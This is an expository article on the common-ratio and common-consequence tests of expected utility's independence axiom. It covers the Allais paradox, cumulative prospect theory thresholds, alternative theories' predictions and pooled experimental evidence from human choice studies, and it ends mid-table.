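# Common-ratio and common-consequence tests of the independence axiom, in people and in language models

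## The two tests and the axiom behind them

The common-ratio and common-consequence tests check whether a decision-maker obeys the independence axiom, the assumption that gives expected utility theory most of its content. Each test consists of two choices between gambles, and the second differs from the first in a way that should not affect the preference if the theory is right. The experimenter multiplies all the winning probabilities by the same factor in the common-ratio test, and replaces an outcome that both gambles share in the common-consequence test. Many people change their preference anyway. The French economist Allais proposed both tests as thought experiments in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). Economists and psychologists have since run them on people many times, and researchers have begun to put similar questions to language models.

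### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible prizes and their probabilities. An 80% chance of $4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is $3,000 for sure, which has a single prize with probability 1.

The oldest rule for ranking lotteries is to compare their expected values: multiply each prize by its probability and add up the results. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, recounts how Pascal and Fermat took this rule for granted and how an example by Nicholas Bernoulli upset it in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Every possible ending adds fifty cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would give up more than a moderate sum to play once. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli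 independently answered that $2,000 need not be worth twice as much to a person as $1,000. They gave each prize x a utility u(x) and averaged the utilities instead of the money:

expected utility = q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

where the q's are the probabilities. For a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the coin game is then worth about $9.

The function u can have almost any increasing shape, so expected utility theory can describe both cautious people and gamblers. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so one can set u(0) = 0 without losing anything. But the theory requires probabilities to enter only as multipliers of utilities, and both tests examine that restriction.

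### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, derived the expected utility formula from a few conditions on preferences. *The Allais paradox*, by Mongin, uses a version with three conditions. A person must be able to rank any two lotteries, with no cycles in the ranking; the ranking must be continuous in a technical sense; and it must satisfy independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence separately, but their followers made it explicit over the next few years. A person meets all three conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries the way the person does.

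Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". The independence axiom states that for all lotteries X, Y and Z, and every number α strictly between 0 and 1,

X ≽ Y if and only if αX + (1−α)Z ≽ αY + (1−α)Z.

The independence axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, not change which of the two a person prefers. The mixture αX + (1−α)Z is a single lottery that gives each prize the same overall probability as playing X with probability α and Z with probability 1−α.

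Machina gives the usual argument for the axiom. Suppose a coin lands tails with probability 1−α, in which case you receive Z whatever you chose. Before the toss, you have to say whether you want X or Y if it lands heads. Your answer matters only if the coin does land heads, and then you face a plain choice between X and Y, so it seems only rational to choose as you would have with no coin. This is an argument about how people ought to choose, but Machina notes that it also did much to persuade economists that expected utility describes how they actually choose.

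### The two classic problems

The best-known common-ratio problem comes from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky:

- First choice: $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- Second choice: a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. The typical violation is to take the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

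Allais's common-consequence problem, usually just called the Allais paradox, runs as follows in its dollar version (his own amounts were 100 million and 500 million francs):

- First choice: $1 million for sure, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second choice: an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

The shared outcome here is an 89% chance of $1 million. It is listed separately only in the risky option, but the safe option includes it too, since "$1 million for sure" is the same as an 11% chance of $1 million plus an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing the shared 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options gives the second choice. The typical violation is to take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

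Economists generally trace the common-ratio problem to Allais's 1953 article as well. Mongin notes that Allais's example had a more complex structure than the textbook version and that, to his knowledge, nobody has tested the original.

### Five lotteries for both problems

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) writes both problems with the same five lotteries, although the two look unrelated and most experimenters have studied them separately. The possible outcomes are a high prize H, a smaller prize M, and nothing. Let p be the chance of H in the unscaled risky lottery, and let r be the factor that scales the probabilities down. Both lie between 0 and 1, and any remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing.

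| Lottery | General form | Kahneman and Tversky's numbers (p = 0.8, r = 0.25) | Allais's numbers (p = 10/11, r = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M for sure | $3,000 for sure | $1 million for sure |
| B | H with chance p | 80%: $4,000 | about 91%: $5 million |
| B′ | H with chance pr, M with chance 1−r | 20%: $4,000; 75%: $3,000 | 10%: $5 million; 89%: $1 million |
| C | M with chance r | 25%: $3,000 | 11%: $1 million |
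| D | H with chance pr | 20%: $4,000 | 10%: $5 million |

A common-ratio problem pairs the choice between A and B with the choice between C and D. A common-consequence problem pairs the choice between A and B′ with the same choice between C and D. Problems that share C and D in this way are called connected problems, and three choices are enough to run both tests at the same p, r and prizes. Kahneman and Tversky's problem has no B′ and Allais's has no B, but the other numbers in each problem determine the missing lottery. McGranaghan and colleagues give an example with small stakes: A is $27 for sure, B is a 90% chance of $35, B′ is a 9% chance of $35 and a 90% chance of $27, C is a 10% chance of $27, and D is a 9% chance of $35.

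The last three lotteries are all mixtures that contain A or B:

- B′ = rB + (1−r)A
- C = rA + (1−r)(nothing)
- D = rB + (1−r)(nothing)

Let X be A and Y be B in the axiom. If the third lottery Z is "nothing", the axiom ties the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D, and the common-ratio test compares these two choices. If Z is A, the axiom ties the choice between A and B to the choice between A and B′, because mixing A with A gives A. The common-consequence test compares the choice between C and D with the choice between A and B′, so the person taking it never chooses between A and B.

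Treating B′ as a mixture of A and B assumes that people care only about the final probabilities, however the lottery reaches them. Mongin calls this the principle of compound lotteries, and he points out that a violation in either test could logically be a failure of that principle, of independence, or of both. Even rewriting "$1 million for sure" as an 11% chance and an 89% chance of the same $1 million may affect choices, since some experimenters have found that people choose differently when an outcome is split in two. Most decision theorists still blame independence, partly because it is easier to build alternative theories that keep the compound-lottery principle.

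### What expected utility implies for the three choices

With u(0) = 0, a person who maximises expected utility makes the three choices as follows:

- A over B if u(M) > p·u(H), that is, if u(M)/u(H) > p.
- A over B′ if u(M) > pr·u(H) + (1−r)·u(M), that is, if r·u(M) > pr·u(H), or u(M)/u(H) > p.
- C over D if r·u(M) > pr·u(H), that is, if u(M)/u(H) > p.

All three choices depend on whether the utility of the middle prize, u(M), is more than p times the utility of the high prize, u(H). The factor r doesn't change which option is better, but it does change by how much. The gap in expected utility between A and B is u(M) − p·u(H), and the gap in each of the other two choices is only r times as large. The size of the gap makes no difference to someone who always picks the better option, but it will matter for people and models that sometimes answer at random.

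The theory doesn't determine which side of p the ratio falls on. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem the threshold is 0.8. A person who values money in proportion to its amount has a ratio of 0.75 and should gamble both times. A person whose utility is the square root of the prize has a ratio of about 0.87 and should play safe both times. Allais's threshold of 10/11 is much harder to reach. Someone with logarithmic utility would take the sure $3,000 if they already owned less than about $5,000, but would take the sure $1 million only if they owned less than about ten cents. A person who takes the million can still be an expected utility maximiser if their utility function is very flat between $1 million and $5 million, but they must then also choose C over D.

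### The four answer patterns

Each test has two choices with two options each, so there are four possible patterns of answers. The patterns are the same for both tests, except that B in the common-ratio test is replaced by B′ in the common-consequence test.

| First choice | Second choice | Under the independence axiom |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | consistent (safer option both times) |
| B or B′ | D | consistent (riskier option both times) |
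| A | D | violation (the typical one) |
| B or B′ | C | violation (the reverse) |

Mongin checks the typical violation against Allais's numbers without setting u(0) to zero. In millions of francs, choosing A over B′ means u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Choosing D over C means 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) < 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0), and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.11u(100) < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). No utility function satisfies both of the resulting inequalities. The one exception to the table is a person who finds the options exactly equally good, because they can answer in any pattern without violating the axiom.

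A single person's answers can violate the axiom, but the common-ratio and common-consequence effects are imbalances across many answers, in which people choose A and then D more often than B and then C. Equivalently, a larger share of people choose A in the first choice than C in the second. When B and then C is more common, researchers call this a reverse effect. How often each effect appears varies considerably with the design of the experiment.

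### The probability triangle

Economists usually picture these lotteries as points in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of winning nothing, the vertical axis shows the probability of winning H, and the remaining probability is the chance of winning M. The lottery at the origin gives M for sure, the one at the bottom right corner gives nothing for sure, and the one at the top corner gives H for sure. Moving up or to the left always improves the lottery.

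Lottery A is at the origin. B is on the sloping edge from the top corner to the bottom right corner, because it gives either H or nothing. B′ is a fraction r of the way along the straight line from A to B. C is on the bottom edge and D is on the sloping edge, both near the bottom right corner when r is small. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, the coordinates are (0, 0) for A, (0.2, 0.8) for B, (0.05, 0.2) for B′, (0.75, 0) for C and (0.8, 0.2) for D.

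The segment from C to D is parallel to the segment from A to B and r times as long, so it has the same length as the segment from A to B′. A, B′, D and C are therefore the corners of a parallelogram. The common-consequence test slides the segment from A to B′ across the triangle without changing its length or direction, while the common-ratio test shrinks the segment from A to B towards the bottom right corner.

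An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. Machina shows that for an expected utility maximiser these curves are parallel straight lines, because the probabilities enter the formula only as multipliers. With u(0) = 0, their slope is u(M)/(u(H) − u(M)), and this slope determines preferences over the whole triangle. The line from A to B has slope p/(1−p). If the indifference lines are steeper than that, the person prefers A to B, A to B′ and C to D; if they are flatter, all three preferences reverse. Someone who strictly prefers A in the first choice and D in the second cannot have parallel straight indifference lines, so theories that allow such violations need indifference curves that are not straight or not parallel.

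### What Allais was arguing

Allais's examples are now used to test actual behaviour, but he meant them for a debate about how a rational person should choose. In May 1952 the leading decision theorists met in Paris, where Allais argued against a mostly American group that included Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage. Mongin read the proceedings and found that hardly anyone there defended expected utility as a description of real behaviour. Samuelson said he had given up on its empirical validity and would defend it as a standard of rational choice. Allais replied that the only real question was whether a rational man should follow it.

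In his 1953 article, titled in English "The behaviour of rational man in the face of risk", Allais proposed a less demanding definition of rationality. It has three conditions: a rational person ranks the options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never picks a lottery when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of prize. These conditions do not imply independence. Allais offered his examples as choices that a very prudent but perfectly reasonable person would make. Such a person might take the sure million because it is sure, but try for the larger prize when neither option is certain. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) called the paradox "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed it to a preference for security near certainty.

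Mongin thinks these reasons are enough to show that the choices are not irrational, but not enough to show that obeying expected utility is. He believes Allais was tempted by that stronger conclusion. Munier (2022), in *Sur une importante conjecture historique de Philippe Mongin*, re-examined Allais's writings and found further support for the view that Allais's aim was normative.

Savage gave the A-then-D answers when he first saw the problem, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Some of the early experimenters wanted to know whether other people would do the same. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 subjects to choose, showed them a written argument against their answers, and let them choose again; 17 of the 29 ended up with Allais's pattern. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper looked only at people's choices, not their reasons. According to Mongin, the prevailing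 reading of the Allais paradox as an empirical refutation of expected utility dates from that paper.

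## What theory says each test can detect

Some kinds of independence violation show up in only one of the two tests. Connected problems let us work out which kinds, because they differ only in whether A is compared with B or with B′.

B′ is a blend of A and B. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, it means playing B with probability 25% and otherwise receiving the sure $3,000, which gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of $4,000, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. So if someone with stable preferences gets different results on the two tests, they must treat this blend differently from B.

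### The mixture identity

McGranaghan and colleagues express this with indifference values. Hold p, r and the middle prize M fixed and let the high prize H vary. Let h(A,B) be the value of H at which a person finds A and B equally good. The person prefers A when H is smaller than that and B when it is larger, so a lower indifference value means more willingness to take the risk. Define h(A,B′) and h(C,D) in the same way. Then there are three differences to look at:

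- common-ratio shift = h(A,B) − h(C,D)
- common-consequence shift = h(A,B′) − h(C,D)
- mixture shift = h(A,B) − h(A,B′)

Subtracting the second from the first removes h(C,D) and leaves

common-ratio shift − common-consequence shift = mixture shift.

A positive common-ratio or common-consequence shift is the preference that produces the usual effect. A positive mixture shift is a mixture preference. If the three indifference values are $36, $34 and $30, the shifts are $6, $4 and $2. For an expected utility maximiser, all three shifts are zero because the choices depend on the same threshold p.

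This is arithmetic, so it holds for anyone with three indifference values, whatever their psychology. Each of the three shifts can be positive, zero or negative, which gives 27 combinations, but only 13 can occur, one for each way of ranking three numbers with ties allowed. A person with a positive common-ratio shift and a negative common-consequence shift must have a mixture preference, because h(C,D) then lies above h(A,B′) and below h(A,B).

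The same identity holds for choice shares. The net common-ratio effect is the share of people who choose A over B minus the share who choose C over D. The net common-consequence effect is the same difference with B′ in place of B. The first effect minus the second therefore equals the share who choose A over B minus the share who choose A over B′.

### Why a disagreement requires a failure of betweenness

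Betweenness is the rule that a blend of two lotteries ranks between them, so a person who finds the two equally good must find every blend of them just as good. Independence implies betweenness (let the third lottery in the axiom be one of the two being compared), but a person can satisfy betweenness and still violate independence.

When H equals h(A,B), A and B are equally good. Betweenness then implies that B′ is exactly as good as A, so h(A,B′) equals h(A,B). The mixture shift is therefore zero, and the other two shifts are equal. So the two tests can disagree about a person's preferences only if betweenness fails.

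The same logic applies to single answers. Three choices have eight possible answer patterns:

| A or B | A or B′ | C or D | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | pass | pass |
| B | B′ | D | pass | pass |
| A | A | D | typical violation | typical violation |
| B | B′ | C | reverse violation | reverse violation |
| A | B′ | D | typical violation | pass |
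| A | B′ | C | pass | reverse violation |
| B | A | D | pass | typical violation |
| B | A | C | reverse violation | pass |

In the last four rows, the person prefers A to B but B′ to A, or B to A but A to B′. Both combinations violate betweenness, and the person fails exactly one test in each. No row has violations in opposite directions, because the typical violation requires choosing D and the reverse violation requires choosing C. A common-ratio effect together with a reverse common-consequence effect can therefore appear only in indifference values or across several sets of choices.

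In the probability triangle, betweenness means that indifference curves are straight but not necessarily parallel. A, B′ and B lie on a straight line. A straight indifference curve through A either contains that line or leaves B and B′ on the same side, so the person must rank both above A, both below it, or both equal to it. A curved one can pass between B and B′, which lets the person rank one above A and the other below. Both tests detect indifference curves that are steeper near A than near the bottom right corner, and a difference between their results comes from curvature.

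Equal shifts don't establish betweenness in general, because B′ is a special kind of blend that mixes a sure prize with a single-prize lottery. Also, a person who answers partly at random can match any of the eight rows without having the preferences that row describes.

### Cumulative prospect theory, step by step

Prospect theory attributes violations of independence to probability weighting, and its later version gives exact predictions for all five lotteries. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replaced the utility of each prize with a value v(x), measured as a gain or loss from a reference point, and replaced its probability with a decision weight. For gains, the decision weight of a prize is w(chance of winning at least that prize) − w(chance of winning more than that prize), where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. This is called cumulative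 prospect theory because w applies to cumulative probabilities. With v(0) = 0, the five lotteries are worth:

- A: v(M)
- B: w(p)·v(H)
- B′: w(pr)·v(H) + [w(pr+1−r) − w(pr)]·v(M)
- C: w(r)·v(M)
- D: w(pr)·v(H)

Each choice then comes down to the ratio v(M)/v(H). The person prefers

- A to B if v(M)/v(H) > w(p)
- A to B′ if v(M)/v(H) > w(pr) / [1 − w(pr+1−r) + w(pr)]
- C to D if v(M)/v(H) > w(pr) / w(r)

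If w(q) = q, all three thresholds reduce to p and the person obeys independence. Otherwise the thresholds usually differ, and a person whose ratio falls between two of them changes their answer.

To estimate w, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. They fitted the function

w(q) = q^γ / [q^γ + (1−q)^γ]^(1/γ)

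to each student's answers for gains, and the median γ was 0.61. To get w(0.8), for instance, compute 0.8^0.61 = 0.8727 and 0.2^0.61 = 0.3747. Their sum is 1.2474, which raised to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.4368, and 0.8727/1.4368 = 0.607. The other weights follow in the same way:

| | Kahneman and Tversky's numbers | Allais's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| w(p) | w(0.8) = 0.607 | w(10/11) = 0.724 |
| w(pr) | w(0.2) = 0.261 | w(0.1) = 0.186 |
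| w(r) | w(0.25) = 0.291 | w(0.11) = 0.195 |
| w(pr+1−r) | w(0.95) = 0.793 | w(0.99) = 0.912 |
| Threshold, A against B | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Threshold, A against B′ | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Threshold, C against D | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A person commits the typical violation when their ratio is high enough for them to choose A but too low for them to choose C. This range is 0.61 to 0.90 in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem and 0.68 to 0.95 in Allais's common-consequence problem. The connected problems, which appear in neither paper, have ranges of 0.56 to 0.90 (common consequence with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers) and 0.72 to 0.95 (common ratio with Allais's numbers).

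Whether a person falls inside a window depends on v. Tversky and Kahneman's median value function for gains was v(x) = x^0.88, which makes v(3,000)/v(4,000) = 0.75^0.88 = 0.78. A person with the median parameters therefore takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the scaled-down choice, as most people do. This person's indifference values are about $5,290 for A against B, $5,830 for A against B′ and $3,390 for C against D. For an expected utility maximiser with the same v, all three would be $3,870.

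For Allais's own prizes of $1 million and $5 million, the ratio is 0.2^0.88 = 0.24, far below the window, so the median parameters predict the risky option both times and therefore no paradox. With this w, the theory predicts the typical violation only if the exponent is between about 0.03 and 0.24. This doesn't refute the theory, because the exponent was fitted to the students' gambles, which paid at most a few hundred dollars, and may be a poor guide to how people value millions. It does show that probability weighting produces the Allais paradox only with a suitable value function.

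The thresholds also show that the two tests respond to different properties of the weighting function. The common-ratio shift is positive when w(pr)/w(r) > w(p), which is a condition on ratios of weights. McGranaghan and colleagues prove that the 1992 function satisfies it for every p and r if γ is between 0.279 and 1. (Below 0.279 the function stops being increasing.) After raising both sides to the power γ and cancelling, the condition becomes

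[p(1−r)]^γ + [r(1−p)]^γ + [(1−p)(1−r)]^γ > (1−pr)^γ.

The three terms in brackets on the left add up to 1−pr, so when γ is below 1, the sum of their γ-th powers is greater than (1−pr)^γ.

The common-consequence shift is positive when 1 − w(pr+1−r) > w(r) − w(pr). Each side is the weight added when a probability rises by r(1−p). On the left the probability rises to 1, and on the right it rises from pr to r. In Allais's problem the rise is one percentage point, which adds 0.088 to the weight when going from 99% to 100% but only 0.009 when going from 10% to 11%.

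A weighting function can satisfy one condition without the other. For example, if w(q) = q², then w(pr)/w(r) equals w(p) for every p and r, so a person with this function passes every common-ratio test. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, their threshold is 0.64 for both A against B and C against D. But their threshold for A against B′ is 0.29, so they commit the typical common-consequence violation whenever v(M)/v(H) is between 0.29 and 0.64. Passing any number of common-ratio tests therefore doesn't show that a person treats probabilities as expected utility requires.

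The opposite case can arise at some values of p and r, but not at every value. If someone who fits this theory had a common-consequence shift of zero everywhere, equal increases in probability would always add equal weight, so w would be a straight line and they would also pass every common-ratio test.

With γ = 0.61, the threshold for A against B′ is lower than the threshold for A against B at both classic sets of numbers, so the person is less willing to take the risk when it is offered as a blend. The order can reverse when p is small and r is large. For example, at p = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the threshold is 0.194 for B′ and 0.186 for B, which is a slight mixture preference.

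### What the main theories predict

McGranaghan and colleagues derived the signs of all three shifts for the leading alternatives to expected utility, using the parameter values that researchers normally assume:

| Theory | Usual parameters | Common-ratio shift | Common-consequence shift | Mixture shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original prospect theory | γ between 0.279 and 1 | + | + | + or −, depending on p and r |
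| Cumulative prospect theory | γ between 0.279 and 1 | + | + | + or −, depending on p and r |
| Kőszegi–Rabin loss aversion | losses count more than gains | + | + | − |
| Bell's disappointment aversion | disappointment counts more than elation | + | + | − |
| Gul's disappointment aversion | disappointment counts more than elation | + | + (equal to common-ratio shift) | 0 |
| Cautious expected utility | where it departs from expected utility | + | + (equal to common-ratio shift) | 0 |
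| Simplicity preferences | more possible outcomes cost more | + | + | − |

Every alternative predicts both effects because theorists required new theories to explain them. Finding both effects in the same person therefore does little to show which theory is right. The theories differ mainly in the last column.

**Original prospect theory** differs from the cumulative version only in how it values B′, where it gives M the weight w(1−r). The threshold for A against B′ then becomes w(pr)/[1 − w(1−r)]. With the 1992 weighting function, this threshold is 0.60 for Kahneman and Tversky's numbers and 0.62 for Allais's.

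**Bell's and Gul's theories** both assume that people dislike outcomes that fall short of a benchmark. In Bell's, the benchmark is the lottery's expected utility, so a lottery that pays H with chance p has a value of p·u(H)·[1 − β(1−p)], where β measures the dislike of disappointment. If u is proportional to money, β is 0.5 and M is $3,000, Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities give indifference values of $4,167 against B, $4,375 against B′ and $3,906 for C against D. The high prize must be larger in B′ than in B because the expected utility of B′ is above that of $3,000, so even winning $3,000 counts as a disappointment.

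In Gul's theory, the benchmark is the lottery's overall value, including the effect of disappointment. When a person finds A and B′ equally good, the overall value of B′ is u(M), so winning M is neither a disappointment nor a pleasant surprise. Blending A into B then makes no difference. With the same numbers, the indifference values are $4,125, $4,125 and $3,818, and both shifts are $307. Gul's theory satisfies betweenness in general, as do weighted utility theories, so a reliable difference between the two shifts would be evidence against all of them.

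In **Kőszegi–Rabin loss aversion**, a person compares each outcome with everything else the same lottery could have paid, and weighs shortfalls more heavily than gains. McGranaghan and colleagues use the version in which a person's expectations adjust to the option they choose. Its formula for lotteries with one prize is the same as Bell's, so the two theories differ only at B′. With the numbers above and a loss-aversion parameter of 0.5, the indifference value against B′ rises to $4,844, which makes the common-consequence shift more than three times the common-ratio shift.

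**Cautious expected utility** describes a person who is unsure of their own utility function. For each plausible function, they work out the sure amount that a lottery is worth, and they value the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. The sure prize M is worth M under every function. If the lowest amount for B is also M, then B is worth exactly M under some function and M or more under the rest. The same is true of B′, so blending doesn't change the lottery's value here either.

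**Simplicity preferences** subtract a penalty that grows with the number of possible outcomes. A has one outcome, B, C and D have two each, and B′ has three. The penalty cancels between C and D but favours A over both B and B′. The effect is strongest against B′, which has the largest penalty and offers only r times B's gain in expected utility over A.

Other combinations are possible outside the usual parameter ranges. If people enjoy elation more than they dislike disappointment, Bell's theory reverses all three signs. Original prospect theory with γ above 1 predicts a reverse common-ratio shift and an ordinary common-consequence shift. With these functional forms, none of these theories allows a positive common-ratio shift with a negative common-consequence shift. McGranaghan and colleagues found that combination over much of the range they tested, and proposed an "upside potential" model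 to account for it.

### Four psychological explanations

The formal theories are based on a smaller number of ideas about how people choose their answers, and those ideas lead to different predictions for the two tests.

Under the 1992 weighting function, people become less sensitive to changes in probability the further they are from certainty or impossibility. With γ = 0.61, raising a chance from 90% to 100% adds 0.29 to its weight and raising it from 0 to 10% adds 0.19, but raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05. The function therefore predicts violations of independence even when no option is certain. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Drazen Prelec in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. With a 32% chance of $20,000 added to both options, most preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 plus a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000.

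A second explanation is that certainty has a special pull. The simplest way to formalise it is to add a fixed bonus k to the utility of any sure option. The person then prefers

- A to B if u(M) + k > p·u(H)
- A to B′ if u(M) + k/r > p·u(H)
- C to D if u(M) > p·u(H)

Both effects follow, but in utility terms the common-consequence shift is 1/r times the common-ratio shift. The difference in expected utility between A and B′ is only r times that between A and B, so the same bonus outweighs a bigger prize. If utility is proportional to money and k is worth $100, then with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers the common-ratio shift is $125 and the common-consequence shift is $500. Someone who fails only the common-ratio test does not fit this account.

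Third, people may dislike any chance of winning nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, point out that the classic problems can't separate this from a love of certainty, since A is both the only sure lottery and the only one that can't pay zero. Subtracting a fixed penalty k from B, B′, C and D gives the same three conditions as adding a bonus to A. The penalty has to apply whenever winning nothing is possible, whatever the probability. Assigning a very low utility to winning nothing wouldn't produce a violation, because expected utility theory already allows that.

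Changing the shared outcome can separate the two accounts. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues offered a safer option with an 11% chance of $8 and a riskier one with a 10% chance of $10. Both options also had an 89% chance of paying a shared prize, which was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20. A person drawn only to certainty should choose the safer option when the shared prize is $8, which makes $8 certain, and the riskier option otherwise. A person averse to zero should choose the riskier option when the shared prize is $0, because both options can then pay nothing, and the safer option in the other five choices. Of 96 participants, 50 gave answers consistent with expected utility, 13 gave the zero-aversion pattern and none gave the certainty pattern.

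These results count against the pure certainty account, but they don't show that zero aversion is the cause. Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters predicts the same pattern of choosing the gamble when the shared prize is $0 and the safe option for the other five shared prizes.

Better evidence that zero has a special role comes from replacing it with $1, which should hardly matter under prospect theory. When Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues did this in versions of the six-choice experiment, the zero-aversion pattern fell from 14% of participants to 3%. In a common-ratio problem with 198 participants, 13% gave the typical violation and 7% the reverse when the lowest outcome was $0, and 11% gave each when it was $1. But in a common-consequence test with the same participants, the gap between typical and reverse violations was larger with $1 (24% against 16%) than with $0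 (21% against 17%), which zero aversion doesn't explain.

The fourth idea, cancellation, is the only one that predicts different results on the two tests from the start. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper proposed that people simplify a choice by discarding whatever the options have in common. In their example, A and B′ share a 75% chance of $3,000. Discarding it leaves a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $4,000, which is the choice between C and D. Someone who always does this answers both choices in the common-consequence test the same way and passes. A and B have no outcome in common, so cancellation does not prevent a failure on the common-ratio test. If the same person is also drawn to certainty or averse to zero, they can choose A over B, B′ over A and D over C. They then fail only the common-ratio test and appear to have a mixture preference, although they are actually ignoring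 most of the blend.

How often people cancel the part that two options share should depend on how easy it is to see, and it is hard to see when an option is described as "$3,000 for sure". But people don't always cancel the shared part even when it is visible. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a common-consequence problem in which the prizes depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. If the change was below 30 points, both options paid $25,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Although the problem spelled out this shared event, 53% of the managers took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second.

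## What pooled choice experiments found in people

Most alternatives to expected utility predict both effects at nearly every p and r, but experimenters have found them less regularly. The economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected decades of paired choices and re-analysed them in two studies. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022) covered the common-ratio test, and *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) covered the common-consequence test. The economists counted results by design, meaning one pair of choices with particular prizes and probabilities, given to one group of people.

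| | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 39 | 29 |
| Designs | 143 | 81 |
| Observations (one person's pair of answers) | 14,909 | 8,947 |
| Designs with the standard effect | 85 (59.4%) | 38 (46.9%) |
| Designs with no effect | 43 (30.1%) | 27 (33.3%) |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 15 (10.5%) | 16 (19.8%) |

### Which experiments went into the pools

Blavatskyy and his co-authors wanted experiments close to the classic format, in which the same person makes both choices, one option is certain and the worst outcome is zero. For the common-ratio study, they searched the Scopus database for articles with "common ratio" and "experiment" in the title, abstract or keywords, and added articles they already knew from their work on the common-consequence test. That gave 24 usable articles. They found eight more in reference lists, and readers of a first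 draft suggested another seven. They left out designs with losses, non-monetary prizes or no sure option. If an experiment repeated its questions, they kept only the first round, because people might learn from repetition.

The common-consequence search returned 165 articles in October 2017, most of them purely theoretical. Only 22 had new data on the classic test. Another 11 came from reference lists, though some experimenters could not or did not provide usable data. The study's manuscript counts 30 articles and 83 designs, apparently because it lists two groups of Ugandan farmers twice.

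The pooled data don't include the best-known common-ratio experiment, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, because its raw data are lost and the published percentages don't show how many people gave each pattern of answers. Blavatskyy and colleagues tried to reconstruct the patterns for a common-consequence problem in the same paper, and got a count of minus three people for the reverse violation. They set this to zero and found that dropping the experiment made little difference.

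Many of the articles were about something else, such as smoking, drug use, or how politicians and couples make decisions. Blavatskyy and colleagues argue that this limits publication bias, since researchers studying those topics had no special reason to want a common-ratio effect. But the choice of prizes and probabilities could still be biased, because a researcher who needs some violations to study will probably pick values that are known to produce them.

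### How they classified each design

Both studies use a statistic from Conlisk (1989), in *Three Variants on the Allais Example*. Let d be the share of people who give the typical violation minus the share who give the reverse, v the share who give either one, and n the number of people. Then

z = d·√(n−1) / √(v − d²)

This statistic is the imbalance between the two violations divided by its standard error. It is near zero if they are about equally common, positive if the typical violation is more common, and negative if it is less common. The published counts for the common-consequence test match a cut-off of about 1.65 in either direction, which is the usual cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

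The statistic measures how reliably one violation outnumbers the other, not how often people violate the axiom. In one common-consequence design, 4 of 79 students violated it, all in the typical direction, so z is 2.04 and the design counts as a standard effect. Blavatskyy and colleagues object to reading such results as a defeat for expected utility theory, since the theory correctly describes more than nine people in ten. In an experiment by Butler and Loomes, 27% of 44 people gave the typical violation and 25% gave the reverse, so the design counts as "no effect" although more than half of the people violated the axiom.

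### The regressions

To find out which features of a design matter, both studies fitted a multinomial logit model, which estimates the probability that a person gives each of the four patterns of answers. With "A then C" as the baseline, the model for each other pattern i is

ln(Pᵢ / P_AC) = βᵢ₀ + βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

where the x's are features of the design, such as the size of the prizes. The coefficients are hard to interpret directly, so the studies converted them into average marginal effects. These are the changes in the probability of a pattern when one feature changes and the others stay the same. Across the four patterns they must add up to zero.

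The table gives the effects on the typical violation, in percentage points. Both models use the natural logarithm of the high prize, and the last two rows convert its coefficient to the effect of a tenfold increase in that prize.

| Change in the design | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|
| r falls by 0.1 | +5.4 | not in the model |
| M/H rises by 0.1 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Simple presentation instead of compound or frequency | +21.2 | +13.5 |
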